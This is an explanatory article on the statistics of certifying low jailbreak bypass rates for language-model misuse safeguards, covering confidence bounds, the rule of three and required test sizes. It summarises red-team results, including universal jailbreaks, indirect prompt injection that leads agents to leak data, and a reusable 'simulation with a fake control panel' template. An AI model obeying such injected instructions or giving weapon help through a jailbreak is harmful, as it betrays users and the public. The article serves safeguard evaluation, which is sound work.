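# How many attempts it takes to certify a low jailbreak bypass rate, and how many red-team campaigns have made

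## What it means to certify a bypass rate

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, use *safeguards* to try to keep their models from helping people build weapons or break into computers. Some safeguards are refusals trained into the model. Others are classifiers, separate programs that read the user's text, the model's answer or both, and cut the exchange off when it looks dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes classifiers whose written rules allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. A user who asks plainly for a mustard gas recipe should get a refusal.

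A *jailbreak* is an input written to get a model to give a forbidden answer. Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next. Developers worry most about the *universal jailbreak*, one prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to all, or most, of a set of forbidden questions. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper behind Anthropic's post, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explained that a novice who wants to make a weapon needs specific help at many steps and cannot check the answers. An occasional answer is of little use to the novice, but a strategy that works on nearly every question in effect removes the model's safeguards. Testers differ on how many answers they require. Anthropic's bounty programme required answers to all ten questions on its list. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in its press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*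 (2026), counted an attack as universal when it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

No AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that works with companies to attack their models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. This took ten minutes of expert time on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Since nobody can offer a safeguard that never fails, a developer who wants to reassure regulators or customers has to show that its safeguard rarely fails.

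The evidence comes from red teaming, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a systematic search for vulnerabilities by dedicated individuals or teams. A *red-team campaign* is one organised search, whether by the public, paid bounty hunters, contractors, staff or software. An *attempt* is one query sent to a safeguarded system to bypass it, and a *bypass* is an attempt that obtains the harmful help. Some testers count larger units. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme submitted reports, each with answers to up to ten questions, and an "attack" in FAR.AI's work is a strategy tried on many requests. Because these units differ, a failure rate per query cannot be used as a failure rate per strategy.

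### A rate needs a population and a grading rule

The *bypass rate*, p, is the probability that one attempt, drawn from a stated population of attempts, is a bypass under a stated grading rule. Drop either qualification and the number loses its meaning. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make the point about the "attack success rates" that fill the jailbreaking literature. Such a rate is the fraction of some particular set of attacks that worked, and it serves as an estimate of a quantity in a wider population. That quantity has no definite value until someone has fixed which harmful requests the attackers pursue and in what proportions, under what conditions they work, and what counts as success. In symbols, let A be an attempt drawn at random from a population D, and let s(A) equal 1 if the response meets the success criterion and 0 if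 it does not. Then

p = Pr[ s(A) = 1 ], with A drawn from D.

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate is not a property of the model, because changing the elicitation method, the scoring rule or the sampling changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

Anthropic has measured very different bypass rates for Claude on different sets of prompts. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, it reported a rate of 86% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers and 4.4% with them. Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random tenth of the queries that people had sent during the bounty programme. On those, the rate was about 14% for a model with ordinary safety training and no classifiers, and 0.5% with classifiers on both input and output. The model versions and classifiers differed somewhat between the two exercises, but much of the gap must come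 from how the researchers assembled the prompts, so neither 86% nor 14% is "the" bypass rate of Claude without classifiers. For the synthetic set, they discarded any prompt that failed even against a model with no safety training. They described no such filter for the human queries, and a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of those. They think this is probably because participants reworded the questions to get past the safeguard and changed their meaning in the process.

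The measured bypass rate depends just as much on the grading rule. Sharma and colleagues scored each answer in their bounty programme against a checklist drawn from an unguarded model's answers. When an answer needed only half the unguarded model's detail to count, nine of the 113 reports succeeded on more than six of the ten questions. When the same answers needed detail similar to the unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five. A precise rule can also be irrelevant to safety, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' example of a test that counts a response as harmful whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". They also distinguish the criterion a tester cares about, which an ideal expert would apply, from the judge that does the grading in practice, often another language model. The judge's mistakes affect the measured rate.

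*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a *discovery rate*, the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities" found per query sent, which can be mistaken for a bypass rate. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that answers more than five of eight target questions in enough detail. Against one of the paper's systems, red-teamers found two in 226,000 queries, or one per 113,000. The share of queries that obtained harmful help was almost certainly higher, because the discovery rate counts attack strategies, not successful queries. Each of the two strategies had to obtain at least six answers, and answers obtained by weaker attacks are not counted. The discovery rate is not enough to calculate how much higher the share was.

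### Zero bypasses in 100 attempts

Suppose a tester sends 100 attempts drawn at random from the stated population and sees no bypass. The *estimate* of the bypass rate is the number of bypasses divided by the number of attempts, here 0/100, or zero. This is a reasonable single guess, but it includes no measure of how far off it might be.

If a safeguard's true bypass rate is p, each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so 100 independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^100.

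| True bypass rate | Chance of no bypass in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.5% |
| 0.5% | 60.6% |
| 1% | 36.6% |
| 2% | 13.3% |
| 3% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

Finding no bypasses in this test is good evidence against a bypass rate of 5%, but it does very little to distinguish a rate of 1% from 0.1%. A safeguard with a 1% rate would pass with no bypasses more than a third of the time.

An *upper confidence bound* is the bypass rate at which a result as good as the observed one would occur only as often as the tester's tolerable chance of error, by convention 5%. For 100 attempts with no bypasses, solving (1 − p)^100 = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of 2.95%. At any higher bypass rate, such a result would occur less than 5% of the time. When n attempts produce no bypasses and n is large, the bound is approximately 3/n. To *certify* a bypass rate is to run a test whose upper bound is at or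 below the claimed rate. A test of 100 attempts with no bypasses therefore certifies a rate of 3%, but certifying 1% takes more attempts.

The normal approximation, a common way to calculate confidence intervals, does not work when a test finds no bypasses. The Anthropic work uses it for its error bars, calculating the interval from the estimate e and its standard error, √(e(1 − e)/n). For 4.4% of 10,000 prompts, this gives a sensible range of about 4.0% to 4.8%. With no bypasses, e and the standard error are both zero, so the interval is the single point 0%, however many attempts the tester made.

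FAR.AI faced the same difficulty when measuring the cost of a jailbreak. It ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models and found no universal jailbreak on two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* puts the cost of finding one on those two models at more than $14,200. A lower bound is the right kind of claim after a search that finds nothing, but this one has no confidence level. If successful attacks turned up at random at a steady average of one per $10,000 spent, a $14,200 search would still find none about a quarter of the time. The claim also doesn't cover attackers with new techniques. FAR.AI assembled its attacks from more than 60 publicly documented techniques, and its report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), presents the exercise as a test against "widely accessible jailbreaks".

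### What 95% confidence promises

The 95% describes the method. If testers repeatedly compute bounds this way, in tests that meet the method's assumptions, the bound will fall below the true rate in at most 5% of the tests. In any one test, the bound either lies above the true rate or it does not. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, repeatedly stressed that the 95% applies to a long run of intervals and never to a single one (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*).

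A 95% upper bound of 2.95% does not mean there is a 95% probability that this safeguard's bypass rate is below 2.95%. People with statistical training often make this mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians read statistical results. In one of those studies, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval. About 2% marked all six as false, and experience made no meaningful difference.

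An invented case shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that out of 1,000 safeguards, 900 have a true bypass rate of 3% and 100 have a rate of 0.1%, and testers make 100 attempts on each. About 43 of the weak safeguards and 90 of the strong ones block every attempt. The testers report "below 2.95%" for all 133, and they are wrong about 43 of them, nearly a third. The other 857 weak safeguards let at least one attempt through, so their bounds are above 3% and correct. Over all 1,000 tests, the method is wrong 4.3% of the time, which is within the 5% that a 95% confidence bound allows.

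The problem comes from looking only at the clean results, which are all an outsider is likely to see if developers publish only their successes. Greenland and colleagues warn that such selective reporting spoils even the limited meaning that a confidence interval has. Estimating the probability that a particular safeguard is strong requires an assumption about how common strong safeguards were before the test, called a prior distribution, and the answer depends heavily on that assumption. With 900 strong safeguards and 100 weak ones, fewer than 1% of the clean announcements would be wrong.

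### Why the bound has one side

Most published confidence intervals are two-sided because most researchers care about errors in both directions. A safety claim only sets an upper limit on the bypass rate. If the true rate is lower than the developer claimed, nobody is harmed, so the whole 5% allowance for error can go to the possibility that the true rate is higher. A two-sided 95% interval instead allots 2.5% to each end, which gives an upper limit of 3.6% after 100 attempts with no bypasses. That limit is more cautious than a one-sided 95% limit only because of the convention. With no bypasses, the lower limit is zero and cannot be too high, so the 2.5% reserved for that error is unused.

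Readers who compare two certificates need to check whether each developer used a one-sided bound or a two-sided interval, since a one-sided 95% upper bound equals the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval. A critic who wants to prove that a safeguard leaks would compute a one-sided lower bound, which supports the claim that the bypass rate is at least some value. After a test with no bypasses, that lower bound is zero, so the test gives no evidence of a leak.

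### The independent-trials model

All of this arithmetic rests on a simple picture of testing. A tester makes n attempts, each of which is a bypass with the same probability p, and no attempt affects another. The number of bypasses then follows the binomial distribution, in which the chance of exactly k bypasses is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Setting k to zero gives the (1 − p)^n behind the table above. Kaur works from the same model and traces the reasoning about clean results to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, whose title asks whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong.

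The model assumes that attempts are independent and that they all have the same bypass rate p. Independence means that, for a given p, knowing the outcome of one attempt does not help predict the next. A shared rate still allows prompts to vary enormously in strength, as long as the tester draws each attempt at random from the whole population. Each draw then has the same chance p of being a bypass, where p is the average bypass rate across the population.

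Greenland and colleagues remark that random sampling is simple to write down as an assumption and difficult to satisfy, and the same is true of the assumptions here. Professional red-teamers do not draw prompts at random, and they learn from each refusal. Both assumptions are tested below, after the calculations that depend on them.

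## How the target rate depends on the number of attacks

A bypass rate that is acceptable for one developer can be too high for another. Suppose one developer sells a model to a firm with 200 vetted employees and expects five attempts a year to misuse it, while another runs a public chatbot and expects a million. If both safeguards have a bypass rate of one in a hundred, the first developer has about a 5% chance of any bypass in a year, while the second should expect 10,000 bypasses.

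### The chance of at least one bypass

Let N be the number of attempts that attackers will make on a deployed system. In the independent-trials model all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Bypass rate p | N = 1 | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63.4% | ~100% | ~100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 99.995% | ~100% |
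| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63.2% | ~100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63.2% |

When N equals 1/p, the chance of at least one bypass is about 63%. So a safeguard that fails on average once in 10,000 attempts will probably fail at least once if attackers make 10,000 attempts. When N is much smaller than 1/p, the chance is close to N × p. When N is ten times 1/p, a bypass is almost certain.

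A developer can also solve the formula for the bypass rate. The chance of any bypass in N attempts stays at or below r if the bypass rate is at most 1 − (1 − r)^(1/N), which is close to r/N when r is small. Keeping the chance to 10% over 10,000 attempts requires a bypass rate of at most about one in 95,000.

### Expected bypasses across all attackers

The chance of at least one bypass is of little use to a developer once it gets close to 100%. Over a million attempts, safeguards with bypass rates of one in 100 and one in 10,000 are both nearly certain to be bypassed at least once, but the expected number of bypasses, N × p, is 10,000 for the first and 100 for the second.

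| Bypass rate p | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |

Unlike the formula for at least one bypass, the expected number of bypasses, N × p, does not require independent attempts, because averages add even when attempts influence each other. It only requires that p be the average rate over all attempts. If attackers copy each other's successes, bypasses will come in bursts, with quiet years and very bad ones, but the long-run average will be the same.

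The expected number of bypasses also doesn't measure how they are spread across people. A million attempts at a rate of one in 10,000 produce about 100 bypasses. If 10,000 people make 100 attempts each, about 100 different people get a harmful answer. If ten people make 100,000 attempts each, almost certainly all ten get harmful answers, about ten each.

To turn this into a target, a developer needs an estimate of malicious traffic. Assume, purely for illustration, that a chatbot handles 100 million queries a day and that one query in a million is an attempt to get help with a weapon. That makes 100 attempts a day, or 36,500 a year. Keeping expected bypasses below one a year requires

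p < 1/36,500, or about 0.0027%.

At a rate of one in a hundred, the same chatbot would have a bypass every day.

At a bypass rate of one in 36,500, the expected number of bypasses is one per year, but the chance of two or more is about 26%, and the chance of none is about 37%. A developer who wanted to be 95% sure of a year with no bypass would need a rate of about one in 710,000.

The target rate is only as accurate as the traffic estimate. If one query in 100,000 were malicious instead of one in a million, the developer would need a rate ten times lower. UK AISI expects new methods of evading safeguards to emerge during deployment and more people to try them, so a target based on launch-week traffic may soon be too lenient. Developers can lower N without improving the safeguard by banning accounts that keep trying, but only to the extent that banned users don't come back under new names.

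### Scoring a model against a budget of attempts

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, includes a robustness score that depends on the number of attempts. Automated attackers converse with the model and change strategy in response to its answers. For a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n. If the attempts were independent, with a bypass rate p, the score would be (1 − p)^n, which falls as n grows. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than the company's earlier models.

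A score for single attempts can look much more reassuring. OpenAI also ran a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacker models had written to defeat its older models. Astra refused 98.2% of the prompts about severe biological harm, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 10.3%. But if each attempt had a 98.2% chance of being refused, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have an 84% chance of at least one success. OpenAI ran both tests on the model alone, without the classifiers it uses in production, so neither score is the bypass rate of the whole safeguard.

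The card also covers *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Here the user is the victim, and a bypass is a harmful action by the agent, such as leaking data. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of attacks and Astra resisted 99.79%, so the bypass rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 attempts for an even chance of a bypass against GPT-5.6 Sol and about 330 against Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages measure successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in production.

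Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, measured how often the same kind of attack succeeds over repeated attempts. It ran 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions, and the version of Astra it tested had safeguards switched on. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged across scenarios, was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From 15 attempts back to one

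If every scenario were equally easy to attack, the formula could be solved for the rate per attempt. For Astra,

p = 1 − (1 − 0.085)^(1/15) ≈ 0.6%,

and for GPT-5.6 Sol the same calculation gives about 2.1%. Scenarios differ, however, and the average over 15 attempts hides how much. Suppose instead that nine tenths of scenarios were impossible to break and the remaining tenth gave way on 11.9% of attempts. The average over 15 attempts would still be 8.5%, but the two cases disagree everywhere else.

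| Attempts per scenario | Every scenario at 0.59% | One tenth at 11.9%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 15 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 44.7% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 10.0% |

The 0.6% figure is too low as an average rate for one attempt because scenarios differ in difficulty. Each extra attempt on an easy scenario adds less to the chance of at least one success than the previous attempt did, so a mixture of easy and hard scenarios needs a higher average rate to reach 8.5% by the fifteenth attempt. At large numbers of attempts, treating the scenarios as alike instead greatly overstates how many will be bypassed. A developer who extrapolated from 15 attempts to 1,000 could be wrong by a factor of ten, so methods for predicting success at large N start from how the rates vary.

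Results from Gray Swan's arena suggest that bypass rates vary widely between scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Against the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts succeeded. Spread evenly over the 37 scenarios, that would be about 324 attempts each. If every scenario had the same 0.5% rate, participants should have broken about 30 of them, but they broke 13. Some of this gap may reflect uneven effort, since participants chose which scenarios to attack. Success rates also varied by type of task. Across all models, attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time on agents that used tools such as email or shopping services, and 2.51% of the time on coding agents.

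Astra's implied 0.6% and the 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 come from different sets of attacks, so they don't show that the two models are about equally robust. People in the competition tried whatever they liked, including many attacks that never worked on any model, whereas Gray Swan chose the attacks in its benchmark from the competition's results. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.5%, five times its rate in the competition. Chouldechova and colleagues call comparisons across such different populations "apples-to-oranges".

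### Harm per bypass

So far every bypass has counted the same. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, defines risk as the likelihood of a hazardous outcome combined with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. If an average bypass does harm h, the expected harm is N × p × h, and a developer who will tolerate a total harm of H needs

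p ≤ H / (N × h).

With the same traffic, a bypass that does a thousand times more harm requires a target rate a thousand times lower. But h is hard to estimate, and nobody can measure it for events like a successful bioweapon. Anthropic has published an early draft of a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which would at least let a developer set different targets for different kinds of jailbreak.

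Sometimes a single bypass does little harm, since an attacker who wants to build a weapon needs help at many steps. For this reason, OpenAI's threat model for biological weapons gives less weight to one response getting past one layer of defence. Suppose an attacker needs ten separate answers and each attempt succeeds 1% of the time. With 100 attempts, the chance of getting at least one answer is 63%, but the chance of getting ten is less than one in ten million. This strongly supports tolerating a higher bypass rate if OpenAI can ban accounts quickly enough to limit attackers to few attempts. The argument is much weaker against a patient attacker, who has about a 54% chance of getting ten or more answers with 1,000 attempts. Needing ten answers instead of one therefore only multiplies the attacker's work by about ten.

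The case for tolerating some bypasses is even weaker for cyberattacks, because once a model has written a working exploit, the attacker can copy it without asking the model again. OpenAI's list of catastrophic scenarios includes a self-spreading exploit against a widely used system.

### Reuse of a universal jailbreak

A universal jailbreak undermines the assumption that an attacker has to bypass the safeguards separately for each answer. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares it to a recipe. Finding it may take a long time, but the attacker can then get the tenth answer almost as easily as the first, and other people can use it too.

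The number of harmful answers then depends on how often attackers discover such a strategy and how many answers they get from it before the developer fixes it. Suppose attackers find a universal jailbreak once in a million attempts and each one yields 500 harmful answers before a fix. A million attempts to find one would then lead to about 500 harmful answers, as many as from a safeguard with no universal jailbreaks and a bypass rate of one in 2,000. A target for the discovery rate therefore has to be stricter than a target for the bypass rate, by a factor equal to the number of harmful answers each jailbreak yields. In this example, fixing jailbreaks in half the time, and so halving the answers each one yields, prevents as many harmful answers as making jailbreaks twice as hard to find.

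Dziemian and colleagues found this kind of reuse in their competition. One participant's template presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel and, with only small changes, succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. For most of the competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, as expected from N × p. For several models, though, they rose faster at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, which may be when participants discovered strategies they could reuse. A bypass rate measured before such a discovery would have underestimated the rate afterward.

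OpenAI thinks that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model based on deep learning. It aims to make finding one take "considerable time and effort", but doesn't put a number on either. It prioritizes attacks that work broadly while still tracking narrow ones that help with an important step.

### Published targets are rare

xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, promised quantitative thresholds in the Risk Management Framework it published in August 2025. One of them, quoted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is an answer rate of "less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". If this applied to independent jailbreak attempts, an attacker would have a better than even chance of success after 14 of them. But the newsletter version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI did not specify whether the rate is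 with or without jailbreaks. Without them, it is only the share of plain requests that the model answers, and it puts no limit on what an attacker can get. The post on LessWrong adds that xAI did not report whether it had met the threshold, and calls compliance little evidence of safety in any case.

xAI's (2026) framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, bases the decision to accept a risk on the scale and probability of harm, safety margins and "an overall judgment". Its acceptance criteria do not include an answer rate.

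No other developer, and no regulator or government institute, appears to have published a numerical target for the bypass rate of a misuse safeguard. FAR.AI comes closest with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, but its 75% figure is the threshold for calling a jailbreak universal, not a limit on how often a safeguard may fail. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI calls how robust models need to be "a complex question" because attackers vary and look for the weakest link. It asks only that developers stop known or easily discovered jailbreaks from working reliably.

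In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues propose a way to judge safeguards without a universal target rate. A developer has red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, then puts that estimate into a quantitative model of how much the AI assistant adds to the risk of misuse. How much effort is enough depends on the model's other inputs, including how dangerous the assistant's help would be, so two developers with equally strong safeguards could reach different conclusions about whether to release. The approach still needs an estimate of who will attack and how hard they will try, which is also what makes N so uncertain.

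## Attempts needed when no bypass is found

The simplest way to test a safeguard against a target bypass rate is a *zero-failure test*. The tester chooses the number of attempts in advance and passes the safeguard only if none of them is a bypass. The tester calculates that number by assuming that attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, so the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n.

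### Deriving the formula

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking the nth root of both sides gives 1 − p = 0.05^(1/n), so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A developer who is still planning the test knows p, the target, and wants n. Logarithms turn the power into a product, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For a target bypass rate of 1%, the formula gives −2.9957 / −0.01005 = 298.07 attempts. The developer needs 299, because a safeguard with a 1% bypass rate would still block 298 attempts in a row slightly more than 5% of the time.

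The *rule of three* is a shortcut for the same calculation. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the formula becomes n ≈ 2.996/p. Rounding 2.996 up to 3 and solving for p gives the rule that after n attempts with no bypass, the 95% upper bound on the bypass rate is about 3/n.

Both approximations, 2.996/n and 3/n, are always slightly above the exact bound, so a developer who uses the rule claims a slightly weaker result than the test supports.

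| Attempts, no bypass | Exact 95% bound | 3/n | Excess of 3/n over the exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.91% | 15% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 2.951% | 3% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.2991% | 0.3% | 0.29% |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 0.03% | 0.16% |

The excess never drops below 0.14% because 2.996 is rounded up to 3. At the sample sizes that matter for safeguards, it is negligible compared with the uncertainty about which attempts to draw and how to grade them.

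The derivation works for any confidence level, not just 95%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends the general formula to medical researchers because it lets them choose their own level. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), a paper on certifying software, gives the approximate bound as ln(1/δ)/n, where δ is the tolerated chance of error. This is 2.3/n for 90% confidence and 4.6/n for 99%.

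### The rule of three in medicine

Doctors faced this problem long before AI developers did. Statisticians usually credit the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In the paper's example, as retold in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002), the standard contrast agent given before a scan causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent describes 167 patients, none of whom reacted.

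Seeing no reactions in 167 patients does not show that the new agent is safer. The 95% upper bound on its risk is about 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's risk. Even if the two agents were equally dangerous, there would be about a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. Showing with 95% confidence that the new agent is no worse would take 1,996 patients without a reaction.

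The rule may be older than the paper. Winkler and colleagues also cite a 1981 note by Louis. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and says its origin is unknown.

People still took zero observed events as a sign of safety after the 1983 paper. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder removals, none of which had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to the loss of a limb or death. The upper bounds ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations, which corresponds to a series of about 750 patients, to 12 in 100, which corresponds to about 25. They therefore thought it "premature or even irresponsible" to call keyhole surgery the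 method of choice for appendicitis on the basis of a single study.

An upper bound is a poor substitute for an estimate, though. According to the drug-safety review, regulatory guidance has companies use the rule of three to assign a frequency to some side effects that were found only after the drug went on sale, which can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. In a trial of 300 patients, a side effect seen in one patient has an estimated frequency of 0.33%, while one seen in none would be assigned 1%.

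Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate of the risk when no events have occurred in n trials. In one of their examples, a hospital put the risk of a serious incident from a misplaced feeding tube at 0.4%, changed its procedure, and then inserted 125 tubes without any known complication. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.4%, so the hospital cannot claim an improvement. Their formula gives 0.32%, which suggests one. A hospital choosing between procedures may reasonably act on the best estimate, but a developer who certifies a safeguard is promising that the rate is not above some value, and 2/(5n) can't support that promise. If the true rate were three times the estimate, 125 tubes would still all go in safely about 30% of the time. To show that the risk had fallen below 0.4%, the hospital would need to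 insert 748 tubes without an incident, which would take about a year at the rate it was inserting them.

Winkler and colleagues object more deeply that the rule ignores everything known before the test. They replace it with a Bayesian calculation, which uses the data to update a prior distribution. For the contrast agent, their prior has an average risk equal to the old agent's and a 95% chance that the risk is below five times that. After 167 patients with no reaction, there is a 95% probability that the risk is below 0.11%, compared with the rule's upper limit of 1.8%.

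That is a very large gain from a prior they describe as equivalent to only 28 patients. Without the prior, a bound of 0.11% would take about 2,700 patients, so nearly all the reassurance comes from assuming that the new agent resembles the old one. Radiologists may have good grounds for that assumption, but a developer whose new model has new capabilities and a new classifier has much weaker grounds, and a regulator has reason to be wary of a prior the developer chose. Winkler and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of prior matters a great deal when there are no events. Even priors meant to be uninformative give very different results after the same event-free test.

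They also show that a high bound isn't always the cautious choice. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule's upper bound for the false alarm rate gave a 1.8% probability that she was ill, while their preferred estimate of that rate gave 5.3%. A high bound can also mislead developers about safeguards. Suppose a developer finds ten bypasses in a month's logs and divides by the bypass rate to estimate how many attempts attackers made. An upper bound of one in 1,000 implies 10,000 attempts. If the true rate is one in 10,000, there were 100,000 attempts, and the developer's estimate misses nine tenths of them.

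### Attempts required for each target

The table gives the smallest number of attempts, all without a bypass, that certifies each target rate. Every entry comes from the exact formula, rounded up.

| Target bypass rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
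| 1 in 100,000 | 230,258 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,302,584 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

The rule of three would give 300, 3,000 and so on up to 3,000,000 attempts in the 95% column. The last value is 4,269 more than necessary, an excess of 0.14%.

Each row takes ten times the attempts of the row above, because a bypass that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many attempts to find on average. The same scaling applies to rates lower than those in the table. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses a target of one failure in a billion, which would take about three billion runs without a failure to establish by sampling alone.

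Raising the confidence level takes comparatively few extra attempts. Moving from 95% to 99% confidence cuts the tolerated chance of error to a fifth but takes only 1.54 times as many attempts, and moving from 90% to 95% takes 1.3 times as many. Each further attempt without a bypass multiplies the chance of error by 1 − p, so the error shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Doubling the attempts squares the error, for example from 5% to 0.25%.

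For the same reason, a developer who can't run enough attempts gains little by lowering the confidence level. After 30,000 attempts with no bypass, the developer can claim a bypass rate below one in 10,000 at 95% confidence, one in 13,000 at 90%, or one in 6,500 at 99%. Even if a regulator accepted 50% confidence, which is too low for a meaningful certificate, showing that the rate is below one in a million would take 693,147 attempts with no bypass.

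A tester who sends and grades one attempt every minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about five hours to certify a bypass rate below one in 100 at 95% confidence. Certifying a rate below one in 10,000 would take 62 working days, and one in a million would take 25 years. Software can send three million queries far faster, but the attempts count only if they come from the population that the claim is about, and replacing people with software may change that population.

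Kaur takes 100,000 independent attempts as an illustrative limit on what is feasible. If all of them failed, the developer could claim a bypass rate of about one in 33,000. Kaur judges a clean result by how far it should shift someone's odds between two hypotheses, that the safeguard has some unacceptable bypass rate and that it has half that rate. Even 100,000 clean attempts shift those odds by less than a factor of two when the unacceptable rate is below about one in 72,000. For harms that rare, Kaur advises relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

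### The chance that a sound safeguard passes

The 5% in a zero-failure test protects the public from a bad safeguard that gets lucky. The test offers no comparable protection to a developer whose safeguard meets the target and who gets unlucky. If the target is p₀ and the true rate is p, the chance of passing a 95% test is very nearly

0.05^(p/p₀).

A safeguard whose true rate is exactly at the target passes only 5% of the time. A safeguard comfortably below the target can also fail. For a target of one in 10,000, tested with 29,956 attempts, the chances are:

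| True bypass rate | Compared with the target | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | twice as high | 0.25% |
| 1 in 10,000 | equal | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 2 times lower | 22% |
| 1 in 43,000 | 4.3 times lower | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 times lower | 74% |
| 1 in 584,000 | 58 times lower | 95% |

The middle column applies to any target in the earlier table, because the chance of passing depends almost entirely on the ratio p/p₀. A safeguard needs a bypass rate 4.3 times lower than the target (ln 0.05 / ln 0.5) to pass half the time, and 58 times lower (ln 0.05 / ln 0.95) to pass 95% of the time.

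Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% widens both margins. A safeguard then needs a bypass rate 6.6 times lower than the target to pass half the time and 90 times lower to pass 95% of the time. The test also takes 54% more attempts, and a safeguard with a bypass rate ten times lower than the target passes 63% of the time instead of 74%.

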